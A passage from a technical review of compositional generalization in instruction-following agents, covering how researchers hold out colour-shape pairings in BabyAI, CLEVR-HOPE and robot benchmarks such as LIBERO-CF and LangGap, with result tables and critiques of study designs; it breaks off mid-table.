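A BabyAI world has one or more rooms with balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. Each mission combines a random layout with an instruction, such as "go to the red ball", "open the green door" or "put the red ball next to the blue box". Longer instructions join several of these with "and", "then" or "after you". The harder of the 19 levels can include mazes, locked doors and objects that block the way.

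*Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) lists six actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and open. The agent normally sees only a seven-by-seven area from its own position. The standard input is symbolic, with three numbers per cell for the type, colour and state of its contents.

An agent that learns by reward gets nothing until it completes the mission. It then receives

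R = 1 − γ · n / N

where n is the number of steps it took, N is the most it may take, and γ is a constant. An agent can also learn from demonstrations, because BabyAI comes with a scripted expert that solves every level. *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (2026) describes a collection of one million demonstrations per level, and *Minari* (2026) adds smaller sets that show each level both in the partial view and with the whole grid visible. In GoToSeq, where the agent has to visit several objects in order, a demonstration averages 72.7 steps, compared with about 13 actions in gSCAN's random split.

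Researchers mostly report the success rate, which is the share of missions the agent completes within the time limit. The agent can take any route, so a detour that would count as a failure under exact match only lowers the reward.

### Imposing a split

BabyAI's standard levels do not hold out attribute combinations for testing. McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) point out in *FOSSIL* that BabyAI has no setting for this. Researchers therefore have to create the split themselves.

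One method is to filter missions by their wording. In BabyAI, each random seed fixes one layout and one instruction. For four of the six levels in *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning*, Hashemi Dijujin, Razavi Rohani and colleagues (2025) reserved a seed for testing if its instruction contained "red box", "green ball", "purple key", "yellow box", "blue ball" or "grey key". These are six of the 18 pairings of colour and type.

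The filter checks only the instruction, so the held-out objects stay in the world. A mission to find a blue key stays in training even if there is a red box in the room. The agent can therefore see many red boxes but never earns a reward for reaching one. gSCAN's red squares are set up the same way and create the same ambiguity, since an agent that fails may have learned to avoid red boxes. *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity* (Spilsbury and Ilin, 2022) also splits its missions by the wording of the goal, with a different set of six pairings.

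A filter on wording can also withhold less than it appears to. In the OpenDoorsOrder level, Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues withheld instructions such as "open the blue door, then open the yellow door". But the level can also generate "open the yellow door after you open the blue door", which describes the same task without containing the withheld string. If applied literally, the filter leaves that mission in training. In their Synth level, they withheld "go to the red box" but not "pick up the red box", although the agent has to go to the box to pick it up.

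The other method is to change the generator. McCallum and colleagues built BabyAI-XGen, a version of BabyAI that lets the designer exclude objects from the world. In their test of new pairings, yellow balls never appear in training, either as targets or as distractors. At test time, the yellow ball is the target and other objects share its colour or its shape. If the agent fails, the reason can't be that it learned to avoid yellow balls when they were distractors.

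### Which networks carried over to new pairings

Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues trained five networks by reward and tested each on 512 held-out missions per level. The most informative level is ActionObjDoor, where the agent has to go to, pick up or open something in a single room. The table gives the mean return (the average reward per mission). The paper reports the gap between training and test returns, so the first column adds that gap to the test return to get the training return.

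| Network | Return, trained instructions | Return, held-out instructions | Success, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No processing of the view before memory | 0.85 | 0.40 | 42% |
| Convolutional network, instruction added late | 0.88 | 0.43 | 46% |
| FiLM | 0.74 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Attention between words and view | 0.95 | 0.74 | 77% |
| ICMO, their own design | 0.96 | 0.97 | 100% |

FiLM uses the instruction to rescale the outputs of a convolutional network across the whole view. It learned the training instructions fairly well but failed almost completely on the new pairings. In ICMO, one of several small networks processes each cell's information together with information from one other cell. The agent's memory, which includes the instruction, influences the choice of that other cell.

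Some held-out scores are low because the agent never learned the level, as the training column shows. On PutNextLocal, where the agent puts one object next to another, FiLM succeeded in only 16% of held-out missions, but its return on the training instructions was also about 0.16. ICMO scored between 98% and 100% on five levels and 86% on Synth, which mixes several kinds of instruction. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

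Spilsbury and Ilin looked at target identification separately. They used GoToLocal, a single-room level with instructions such as "go to the red ball", and showed the agent the whole grid. Their network compares each word with a cell's colour and with its object type separately and, like NeSyCoCo, multiplies the results:

S(cell) = ∏ₐ σ(α · Σ_w sim(a, w) + β)

Here a runs over the cell's attributes, w runs over the words, "sim" measures how similar their learned vectors are, and σ maps each total to a value between 0 and 1. Training also penalises every link between a word and an attribute, so that only the useful links remain. This is called *sparsity*.

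The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine how much of the network's prediction falls on the right cell with how strongly the network predicts that cell.

| Network | Trained pairings | Held-out pairings |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 0.983 | 0.015 |
| Transformer | 1.000 | 0.799 |
| Sparse links, attributes joined | 0.974 | 0.069 |
| Separate attributes, links not sparse | 0.891 | 0.739 |
| Separate attributes, sparse links | 0.951 | 0.951 |

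The sparsity penalty was very harmful when the network treated colour and type as a single unit. No training goal requires a link between the word "blue" and a blue key, so the penalty removes it. When the attributes are separate, the word "blue" keeps its link to the colour because other training goals require it. Without the penalty, some runs also learned false links, such as one between the word "box" and the colour blue.

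The full agent, which adds a planning network, needed about 50 demonstrations per goal to roughly match how earlier methods did on trained goals with 2,500. Unlike Sikarwar and colleagues, Spilsbury and Ilin chose among their saved networks using only scores on trained pairings. They also acknowledge that the method depends on strong assumptions, namely that the agent sees the whole grid and gets colour and type as separate inputs.

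*CAREL* (Saghafian, Izadi and colleagues, 2024) added a training objective and kept the network mostly unchanged. After a successful mission, the network learns to give the agent's observations and the instruction similar internal vectors, and to give mismatched observations and instructions less similar ones. The tests held out either colour-type pairs or orders of objects.

| Level | Training frames | Standard agent | With CAREL |
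|---|---|---|---|
| GoToSeq | 10 million | 41% | 73% |
| OpenDoorsOrder | 3 million | 24% | 79% |
| PickupLoc | 5 million | 35% | 53% |
| PutNextLocal | 7.5 million | 34% | 63% |
| Synth | 20 million | 20% | 28% |

All of these scores except those on Synth come from about halfway through training. The added objective clearly sped up learning, but it may have done so equally for trained and held-out missions. Without scores on trained missions, the table can't show that the agent got better at combining attributes.

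Baseline results also differ between studies. Saghafian and colleagues' standard agent reached 41% on GoToSeq after 10 million frames, while Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues' plain convolutional agent reached 90% after about 11 million. Both studies used the same version of the level, but Saghafian and colleagues used a learning rate seven times higher, and the networks may also differ. Comparing the new methods across the two papers would therefore tell us little.

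### Knowing the target or searching for it

An agent that ignored the instruction and visited every object would eventually reach the right one. To prevent this, Spilsbury and Ilin require the agent to signal that it is done, and a signal in front of the wrong cell ends the mission without reward. Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues describe no such rule, and their results suggest that some agents wandered a lot. On PutNextLocal, the simplest network succeeded in 93% of held-out missions and ICMO in 99%, but their returns were 0.53 and 0.82. By BabyAI's reward formula, the simple network took about two and a half times as many steps per success, a difference that the success rates alone don't show.

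The same problem affects the yellow-ball test. McCallum and colleagues trained transformers on demonstrations, with images of the agent's partial view as input. With perfect demonstrations, the agent succeeded in 16.9% of the yellow-ball missions. Success rose to about 70% when they added imperfect demonstrations and feedback on the agent's actions, given as a reward, a sentence, or both.

The agent also gets these comments at test time, so it could pick up an object, be told it was the wrong one, and try again. McCallum and colleagues checked for this by ending missions as soon as the agent picked up a distractor. The agents with feedback did about as well as before, which is good evidence that they weren't relying on trial and error. But the check used missions like those in training, and the yellow-ball missions would be a more relevant test.

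It is also unclear how the agents did on trained pairings. McCallum and colleagues report success rates of 15.1%, 69.6%, 68.0% and 70.3% for unseen pairings, but they list the same four numbers in another table for missions like those in training. One of the labels must be wrong, unless the scores coincided. If the agent without feedback scored 15% on familiar missions, its low score on yellow balls is not evidence about its ability to combine yellow with ball.

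### Verbs, nouns and the agent's viewpoint

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) asked which features of a world help an agent generalize. They used the same network throughout, except for a different output layer in one comparison. The network was plain, with a convolutional network for the image and LSTMs for the instruction and memory, and they trained it with reinforcement learning.

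The first tests withheld pairings of a verb and an object. In a simulated three-dimensional room, the agent learned to find 43 kinds of object but to lift only 31 of them, and then had to lift the other 12. In a second version, it practised lifting all of them but only under descriptions such as "a green object", so only the phrase was new in the test. It was nearly perfect in both versions. It also learned to put about 20 kinds of object on a bed or a tray, and then succeeded with ten others more than 90% of the time.

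Hill and colleagues note that lifting in this room does not depend on an object's shape. An agent that has learned the motion once can reuse it, so the test mostly measures whether the agent can find the named object and choose the right verb. It is a weaker test of combination than one where the agent has to act differently depending on the object.

To compare worlds, the researchers rebuilt the putting task as a nine-by-nine grid seen from above and cut the number of objects to ten. The agent practised putting three of them.

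| World | Held-out objects put in the right place |
|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view of the whole board | 40% ± 14 |
| Grid, five-by-five view centred on the agent | 60% ± 14 |
| Three-dimensional room, first-person view | 63% ± 6 |

All of these agents scored at least 93% in training. Centring the view on the agent accounts for most of the difference between the grid and the room. The centred view also hides part of the board, so Hill and colleagues tried one large enough to show everything, and the score was 64%. Keeping the agent in the same place in the image seems to help because the same situation then looks the same wherever it happens. BabyAI's standard view does this, but gSCAN's board and the full grid that Spilsbury and Ilin used do not.

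The number of objects the agent practised with probably mattered more than the viewpoint. In the three-dimensional room, it placed held-out objects correctly over 90% of the time after training with about 20 objects, but only 63% of the time after training with three.

Colour and shape were easier. Each agent trained on 96 of the 100 pairings of ten colours and ten shapes, then had to find the other four: red hats, green hats, red ice lollies and green ice lollies. Each test had one distractor that shared either the target's colour or its shape. If the two kinds of distractor were equally common, an agent that used only one attribute would score 75%. The agents averaged 91% in the grid and 97% in three dimensions. With five agents in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

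A network of the same design that only had to choose "left" or "right" from a still image scored 80%, barely above that 75%, while the agent that could move scored 100%. Hill and colleagues conclude that seeing objects from many angles helps the agent to learn colour and shape separately. But part of the gap may come from trouble making out the objects, because the still-image network scored only 95% even on the trained pairings, perhaps because the objects were far away in its one image.

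### The word "not"

The same agent had much more trouble with negation. Hill and colleagues put two objects in the room and asked the agent to find, for example, something that is "not a box". It learned the names of all the objects but practised "not" with only some of them.

| Objects practised with "not" | Trained objects | Held-out objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
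| 100 | 91% | 78% |

After training with six objects, the agent scored below the 50% it would get by guessing, and tended to go to the object it was told to avoid. Hill and colleagues suspect that it learned "not a box" as a name for the other five training objects, instead of learning to apply "not" to any noun. For a noun it had never seen negated, such as "teddy", its only relevant training was "find a teddy", which rewards going to the teddy.

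With 100 objects, most of the problem disappeared. The failure therefore came at least partly from too little variety in training, and the network could learn a fairly general "not". It still made more than twice as many errors on held-out objects as on trained ones.

### An agent without language

An agent may learn to separate colour from shape because its instructions use a different word for each. To test this, Hill and colleagues built a grid task that an agent can do with or without language. The board has four copies each of two objects that differ in either colour or shape. Collecting one kind earns a reward, and collecting the other ends the episode. One agent is told which kind is correct. The other has to pick an object and, if that earns a reward, continue with the same kind.

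Two agents, one with language and one without, trained on half of the colour-shape pairings and were tested on the other half. Counting only episodes in which the first choice was right, the agent without language did slightly worse early in training, on both trained and new pairings, but the difference almost disappeared with more training. Hill and colleagues suggest that language may not be an important cause of the generalization they saw.

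This is weaker evidence than it looks. After choosing a correct first object, the agent without language only has to collect the objects that look identical to the first one, which it can do by comparing whole images without separating colour from shape. The agent with language has to connect "red" and "square" to an object it has never seen, which is harder.

### Orange ducks

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) tested a held-out pairing in a richer setting, a simulated playroom where agents learned to follow instructions and answer questions, mainly by imitating recordings of people who did this together. The researchers chose the pairing, orange ducks, at random and removed the roughly 23,000 episodes that contained an orange duck, whether or not anyone mentioned it. Other orange objects and ducks of other colours remained in the data.

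The researchers then asked the agent to "lift an orange duck" in rooms that also had ducks of other colours, and asked "what colour is the duck?" in rooms with one orange duck. It did almost as well as an agent trained on all the data. The *CLEVR* models did badly on a similar question about colour, but their training withheld half of the colours for each of two shapes, which made shape a useful clue to colour. Removing only orange ducks gives a network little reason to learn to predict colour from shape.

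The lifting test requires the agent to distinguish colours but may not require it to recognise shapes. The distractors were ducks, so an agent that went to anything orange could succeed unless the room happened to contain another orange object. The agent was also unreliable in general. People judged that this type of agent, trained on all the data, responded correctly to 46.8% of their instructions and questions.

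### Learning single words first

*Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement* (Lin, Azaman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether agents combine attributes sooner if they first learn each one separately. The agents were placed in a three-dimensional room with four objects, which came in five colours and five shapes. Training covered 20 of the 25 colour-shape pairings. Some agents trained only on instructions such as "red sphere". Others first learned single words, such as "blue", which meant going to the blue object whatever its shape.

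| Training | Episodes of pair training until trained pairings passed | Until held-out pairings passed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the start | 67,400 | 94,800 |
| Single words first | 600 | 5,500 |

Lin and colleagues describe this as a twentyfold speed-up on held-out pairings. But the single-word stage took another 168,000 episodes, bringing the total to about 173,500, nearly twice as many as training on pairs from the start required. The agent spent most of the single-word stage learning to see and walk, which the other agents had to learn during pair training.

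The pass mark is also lenient. Agents earned 10 for the target and lost 3 for bumping into a wrong object, and they passed if their average reward was at least 9. If the other three objects are drawn at random from the remaining 24 kinds, an average of 0.5 of them share the target's colour. An agent that used only colour to choose would bump into such an object about once in four episodes. If the episode continues after that, the agent's average reward would be 10 − 3 × 0.25 = 9.25, enough to pass.

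A harder test gives better evidence that learning single words first helps. Each target was a pair of shapes in one colour, such as a "red sphere cylinder", and the agents had not trained on such targets. The last two columns give the average reward separately for targets whose colour and shapes overlapped with pairings from training and for targets without that overlap.

| Training | Episodes | Familiar pairings | New pairings |
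|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −29.2 | −36.5 |
| Pairs only | 67,400 | 2.8 | −5.1 |
| Pairs only, for longer | 168,600 | −8.3 | −23.2 |
| Single words only | 168,000 | 1.2 | −4.0 |
| Single words, then pairs | 168,600 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

With the same number of episodes, the agents that started with single words did far better than the others. Some of that gap arose because longer training on pairs made the other agents worse, but the agents that started with single words also beat the earlier versions of those agents. Each condition had only three agents.

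The follow-up, *Human-like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments* (Lin, Kumar and Tan, 2025), introduced determiners such as "few" and "those", or prepositions such as "above" and "behind", in stages, without repeating the separate training on colours and shapes. This time the episode counts include every stage. Starting with four determiners and then adding four more cut training from 870,000 to 770,000 episodes. Agents that began with two prepositions needed 2.18 million episodes to learn the task, while those that started with all eight had not learned it after 3.5 million.

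Training stopped once an agent succeeded 80% of the time. The agents that reached this level scored between 76% and 79% on held-out instructions, only slightly lower. The agent that learned all eight words of the first kind at once scored 77.5%. Learning in stages therefore helped agents learn the task but made no clear difference to how well they generalized.

### What the input gives away

BabyAI's symbolic view lists colour and type separately, as gSCAN's does, so the network only has to connect the word "red" with a number. An image contains the same information, but the network has to learn which patterns of pixels mean "red" and which mean "ball".

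One would expect pixels to make held-out pairings harder, but the results do not line up that way.

| Study | Input | Learns from | Result on held-out pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spilsbury and Ilin | Symbols, whole grid | Demonstrations | Target score from 0.015 to 0.951 |
| Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues, ActionObjDoor | Symbols, partial view | Reward | 4% to 100% success |
| McCallum and colleagues | Pixels, partial view | Demonstrations, some with feedback | 15% to 72% success |
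| Hill and colleagues, grid | Pixels, whole grid | Reward | 91% success |
| Hill and colleagues, three dimensions | Pixels, first-person view | Reward | 97% success |

Separate slots for colour and type are not enough, since FiLM had them in both symbolic studies and scored close to zero. They are not necessary either, because Hill and colleagues' plain network did well from pixels. But the table can't show how much the slots help, because the studies differ in other ways. Hill and colleagues withheld four pairings out of 100, while the two symbolic studies withheld six out of 18. Hill and colleagues also used rooms with two objects, and a wrong choice ended the episode. McCallum and colleagues withheld the object from the world entirely, while the studies in the first two rows withheld it only as a target.

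Saghafian and colleagues also tested their method on images, where it raised the success rate from 50% to 83% on one task and from 77% to 78% on another. They used different tasks and a different base network for these tests, and they do not describe the missions as held-out pairings.

The format of the instruction can help an agent with held-out combinations as much as the format of its view can. In the 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, the agent saw pixels, but its instruction came as separate codes for colour and shape. When they replaced these codes with BERT, a language model trained only on text, the agent had not passed on held-out pairings after 200,000 episodes. With the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, it passed after 72,600, faster than with the separate codes. The agent with CLIP also did fairly well on five colours that were absent from its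 training in the room, with an average reward of 6.9, though those colour words had presumably appeared in CLIP's training captions.

McCallum and colleagues' agents read the instruction through a frozen sentence encoder related to BERT, which turns the whole sentence into one vector. This encoding might explain some of their difficulty with yellow balls, independently of the pixels. None of these studies measured the effect of the view alone, which would require training the same agent on the same split three times: with colour and type in separate slots, with one arbitrary code for each of the 18 kinds of object, and with pixels.

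## How much depends on the other combinations in the training data?

A larger training set usually has both more examples of each combination and more different combinations, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show which helped. Hill and colleagues' agent, for instance, did far better on held-out objects after practising with about 20 objects than with three. Later studies that varied the two more carefully suggest that variety matters more.

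### Shrinking gSCAN

Qiu and colleagues' transformer needed about 40% of gSCAN's 360,000 training examples to keep its accuracy on most splits. That is about 144,000 examples, or more than 200 for each of the 675 possible commands. Without cross-modal attention, the network needed about 70% of the examples.

Qiu and colleagues then made the world smaller by removing blue objects, cylinders and one adverb. This left about 110,000 training examples, and the transformer now needed more than 80% of them. They suggest that it needed a larger share because the data contained fewer combinations.

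But 80% of 110,000 is 88,000, so the smaller world needed fewer examples in total. The change also reduced both the number of examples and the number of combinations, so it can't separate their effects. It may have made the held-out splits harder too, because only three kinds of square remain and, if the splits stayed the same, "green square" is the only phrase in training that joins a colour to "square".

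### Holding out 29 pairs in turn

In *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) separated the amount of training data from its variety more cleanly. They built the CLEVR-HOPE dataset from CLEVR's scenes, whose objects have two sizes, two materials, three shapes and eight colours. They withheld 29 pairs of values, such as "rubber cylinder", one at a time, from both the images and the questions. For each pair, they trained LXMERT, a transformer that answers questions about images, on 25,000, 200,000 and 560,000 questions.

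More data raised accuracy on held-out combinations, but the accuracy gap between held-out and trained combinations levelled off at an average of 5 to 6 points. The gap depended on how many combinations the two attributes allow. It settled between 7 and 14 points for attribute pairs with six combinations, such as material and shape, and was usually close to zero for those with 16 or more, such as material and colour. The training sets were the same size, so models trained on more combinations had fewer examples of each, but they still generalized better.

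The pairs with many combinations all involve colour, which might be easier to combine. To check this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues trained models on 4, 8, 16 or 24 combinations of colour and shape. The gap again widened as the number of combinations fell.

Besides the number of combinations in the training data, how well one attribute predicts another may also matter. If "large rubber" is held out, every rubber object in training is small, so a model can learn to infer size from material, whereas if "cyan cylinder" is held out, cylinders still come in seven colours and shape is a weak clue to colour. The original CLEVR test supports this explanation. Shape was a clue to colour in its training scenes, and accuracy on colour questions fell sharply even though those scenes contained 16 of the 24 colour-shape combinations.

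### Why one held-out pair is not enough

Accuracy also varied by around 25 points from one held-out pair to another, even on questions as simple as "Are any rubber cylinders visible?" about a picture of one object. A model that always answers "no" scores 75% on these questions, so the variation covers about the whole range between that score and 100%.

The result for red squares could differ from the result for green cylinders. gSCAN has 12 colour-shape pairings, between the six where the gap persisted and the 16 where it mostly disappeared. ReaSCAN and the spatial-relation splits also withhold red and yellow squares, so agreement between these benchmarks is not independent evidence about other pairs. Holding out a different pair in each training run would be better, but it requires more training runs.

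CLEVR-HOPE is limited by its use of LXMERT, which was not among the strongest models even in 2024 and relies on a pretrained object detector that may already separate attributes such as shape and colour.

### Which combinations a robot has to practise

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, asked which combinations a training set needs. In their main task, a simulated robot arm puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. They varied the number of tasks in the training set but kept the total number of demonstrations fixed, and they included every object, container and button at least once.

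| Tasks in training | Prediction error, trained tasks | Prediction error, held-out tasks | Success, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.9% |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.3% |

The extra tasks made the robot better at new combinations but hardly changed its error on the tasks it was trained on.

Training sets with the same number of tasks could give different results. A held-out task contains three pairs: object and container, object and button, and container and button. Wang and colleagues counted how many of these pairs had occurred in training. Among training sets of the same size, success generally rose with this count, most clearly in sets of 12 tasks or fewer.

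Sixteen tasks are enough to include every pair. The table shows one way to choose them, with the button colour in each cell.

| | Container 1 | Container 2 | Container 3 | Container 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | red | green | blue | yellow |
| Object 2 | green | blue | yellow | red |
| Object 3 | blue | yellow | red | green |
| Object 4 | yellow | red | green | blue |

Every colour appears once in each row and once in each column, so every object and every container occurs with every button. A robot trained on such a set succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the 48 held-out tasks. A robot trained on all 64 tasks scored 78.6%. When demonstrations were scarce, training on 16 tasks worked better than training on all 64, since each task got four times as many demonstrations.

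Training on a much smaller set of combinations led to almost no generalization. Wang and colleagues trained a robot on four tasks, each with a different object, container and button. Its success rate on the other 60 combinations was 0.4%. Adding one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised this to 54.7%, but lowered the score of a robot that already generalized well.

The robot had seen each task once by the time it reached 54.7%, so the figure does not measure success on held-out combinations, but it is evidence about the original failure. A robot trained from scratch on the same small number of demonstrations did much worse, so the first robot must have learned to grasp, place and press, but it had not learned which part of the instruction should control which action.

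In another task, the robot has to put two objects into different containers. The instruction names only the second container, so the robot must avoid it when placing the first object. With the number of training tasks fixed at 12, the robot wrongly chose that container for the first object less often on held-out tasks when training included more pairings of the first object with the second container.

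These experiments used small sets of tasks, and their policies had no robot pretraining. A test with human demonstrations is barely informative because the robot succeeded in only 11.7% of trained tasks and 13.0% of held-out ones.

### What the bound measures

Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the generalization gap Δ, the difference between average loss in testing and in training. Write p for the training distribution, q for the test distribution and l for the whole instruction. Let lᵢ be one part of it, such as the object, and l₋ᵢ the other parts. The robot's observations and state are z, its action is a, and the loss always lies between 0 and M. Then

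|Δ| ≤ M · ( ‖q(lᵢ) − p(lᵢ)‖₁ + E‖q(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ) − p(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ)‖₁ + E‖q(z, a | l) − p(z, a | l)‖₁ )

Each ‖…‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no overlap. E is an average over the training instructions.

| Term | What it compares between training and test |
|---|---|
| q(lᵢ) − p(lᵢ) | How often each object occurs |
| q(l₋ᵢ \| lᵢ) − p(l₋ᵢ \| lᵢ) | Which containers and buttons accompany a given object |
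| q(z, a \| l) − p(z, a \| l) | What the robot sees and does under the same full instruction |

The proof writes each distribution as a product of these three factors, then replaces the training factors with the test factors one at a time. Each replacement adds one term.

The bound doesn't explain why 16 tasks were enough, however. Suppose the test covers all 64 tasks equally. Each object then occurs with 16 pairs of container and button, but in the 16-task training set it occurs with only four. The term for accompanying parts is

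4 × (1/4 − 1/16) + 12 × 1/16 = 1.5

so the bound is at least 1.5M. Since the loss lies between 0 and M, the gap could never exceed M anyway. The term is also 1.5 for a training set in which each object always goes into the same container but occurs with every button. That set includes only four of the 16 object-container pairs. Wang and colleagues say that covering more pairs reduces this term, but here it stays the same. The evidence for covering pairs comes from the experiments.

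The bound suggests one way to design a policy. If the robot receives only the part of the instruction that matters at the moment, the term for accompanying parts disappears from the bound. With a perfect signal for when to switch to the next part, such a policy generalized well on the 64 tasks even from sparse training. But it could not learn the two-container task, because it was not given the second container's name while placing the first object.

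*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) analyzes the network's intermediate results instead of the distance between distributions. Li proves, under a few assumptions, that a model is guaranteed to generalize only if its steps match those of the task and each intermediate result keeps exactly the distinctions that matter.

In Li's example, a network has to output 1 if an odd number of three binary inputs are 1. It first combines the first two inputs, then adds the third. Training omits 100 and 110, so the network sees "10" as the first two inputs only in 101. If it gives "10" its own intermediate value, it has no trained answer for 100. If the first step can produce only two values, the network has to treat "10" like either "00" or "01". It can't treat "10" like "00", because 001 and 101 require different outputs. It therefore treats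 100 like 010 and gets it right. This depends on having 101 in the training data and on the network using few enough intermediate values that it has to treat some pairs alike.

### What "held out" means after pretraining

Researchers can withhold red squares from a pretrained model's later training or from the examples in its prompt, but the model may already have seen them in pretraining, which could explain a success. A failure probably doesn't mean that the model lacked the concept. To account for this earlier exposure, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also trained LXMERT without its usual pretraining on images and text, and the average gap levelled off at a similar size.

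Invented words give researchers back some control over which combinations a model has seen. In 2022, Sikarwar and colleagues gave GPT-3 and Codex, two early large language models, a three-by-three grid written as text and asked for the location of an object such as "the red circle". One version used ordinary words. Another used invented ones, such as "dax" for red and "qon" for circle, and the models had to work out the meanings from 30 solved examples.

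| Test | GPT-3 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 65% | 95% |
| Invented words | 30% | 25% |
| Invented words, with worked reasoning in the examples | 25% | 70% |

Each score comes from 20 questions, so a five-point difference is a single answer and could easily be chance. Codex's drop from 19 correct answers to 5 is too large to be chance. The worked reasoning also made the task easier by stating what the invented words meant.

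These results come from older models, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current ones. The closest recent test of language models on grids is probably *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), in which six models predict how a grid changes under a series of instructions. Their accuracy falls sharply as the series gets longer. *Grid-Bench* measures how well models keep track of changes rather than how well they handle unseen combinations, since it does not withhold any.

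The evidence is mixed for models that also take images. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) tested models on unseen pairings of objects with colours and with relations, and every model performed poorly on the relations. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) calls attribute binding a persistent bottleneck, including for models that learn by matching images to captions.

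Training on images may also help. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that small models trained only on text linked a colour to a shape by position in the input, while those also trained on images linked the colour to the shape itself. For larger models, the only evidence of this difference comes from probes of their internal states.

### Robots that repeat the old task

Robot policies are well suited to studying this problem because researchers know which tasks the final stage of training included. Many current policies are *vision-language-action models*, which adapt a pretrained vision-language model to output movements. They are nearly perfect on the standard LIBERO tasks, and *Riemann-1.0* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a related kind of model, reaches 99.0%.

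LIBERO mostly pairs each scene with one task. When Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions in *When Vision Overrides Language*, π0.5 still succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 96.9% when it had instructions. In the one group of tasks that share a scene, its success rate without instructions was 10.2%.

The LIBERO-CF benchmark keeps the scenes and changes the instructions in 50 tasks. Some of the new targets had appeared in training only as background, much like red squares in gSCAN.

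| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

When Fang and colleagues removed the object that the robot had handled in training from one group of tasks, average success on the same new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. The policies could therefore carry out some of the new tasks but strongly tended to do the old ones.

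LangGap, introduced by Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, changes one part of the instruction at a time.

| What changed | Tasks | Success of π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original LIBERO tasks) | 40 | 93.8% |
| The object to move | 38 | 29.3% |
| Where to put it | 13 | 0% |
| Which of several similar objects to move | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

Hou and Zhao then added some of the changed tasks to training. Success on five changed tasks rose from 0% to 28% when the training data consisted of those five and one original task, but was only 4% when it consisted of the same five and all 40 original tasks. Over all 59 changed tasks, success was 21.4% before any were added, 22.8% after adding five, and 20.4% after adding 16.

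This is weaker evidence against the value of variety than it seems, because most of the enlarged training set still paired a scene with a single task, so ignoring the instruction still worked most of the time. Both training runs also had the same number of steps, so each new task got a much smaller share of the training when there were 45 tasks instead of six.

### Adding variety without new demonstrations

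In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the requested object swaps places with another one. Five of six policies almost always went to its old location. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues then blocked the route by which the instruction acts directly on the robot's movements, leaving the route through the image intact. Successful reaches, counted more strictly, rose from 29 to 64. Blocking the image route reduced them to zero. π0.5 could therefore locate the object by name to some extent, but the direct route often overrode this ability.

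A method that strengthens the image route and suppresses the direct one raised the success rate on a set of moved-object tasks from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, get larger gains by changing the training. They work with policies that predict future video as well as actions. They pair existing training images with alternative instructions and train the network to mark the part of the image each instruction refers to. This adds new pairings of scene and instruction without new demonstrations of movement.

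Their best policy's score rose from 23.5% to 74.6% on LIBERO-CF, where the strongest earlier method had reached 47.8%. On LangGap, its average across three groups of tasks rose from 37.5% to 71.4%. But many of the tested scenes had contributed labels to the extra training. Without any labels from those scenes, the policy scored 67.7% on LIBERO-CF and 45.8% on LangGap, so most of the improvement carried over to new scenes on the first benchmark but much less did on the second.

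Another test used a real robot with red, green and blue buttons, and demonstrations that only pressed the red one. When asked for the green or blue button, two of three policies never pressed it, and the third pressed it in four of ten trials. After the extra training, all three succeeded in all ten. The labels had shown them where the green and blue buttons were, so only pressing them was still held out.

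## How does a held-out combination differ from a test that sets two attributes in conflict?

A conflict test separates two attributes that always appeared together in training, so the training data don't determine which one matters. With a held-out combination, the training data can determine which attributes matter, and only their pairing is new. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, compared the two designs using the same test object. They also found that adding a related combination to the training data can make a network perform worse on an unseen one.

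### One test object, three training sets

A learner has to sort objects into two made-up classes, "dax" and "fep". Green objects are daxes and purple objects are feps, whatever their shape. The test object is always a green circle, so the intended answer is "dax". The table shows what each of the three training sets contains.

| | Cue conflict: diamond | Cue conflict: circle | Zero shot: diamond | Zero shot: circle | Partial exposure: diamond | Partial exposure: circle |
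|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green (dax) | 50% | test | 50% | test | 50% | test |
| Purple (fep) | none | 50% | 50% | none | 25% | 25% |

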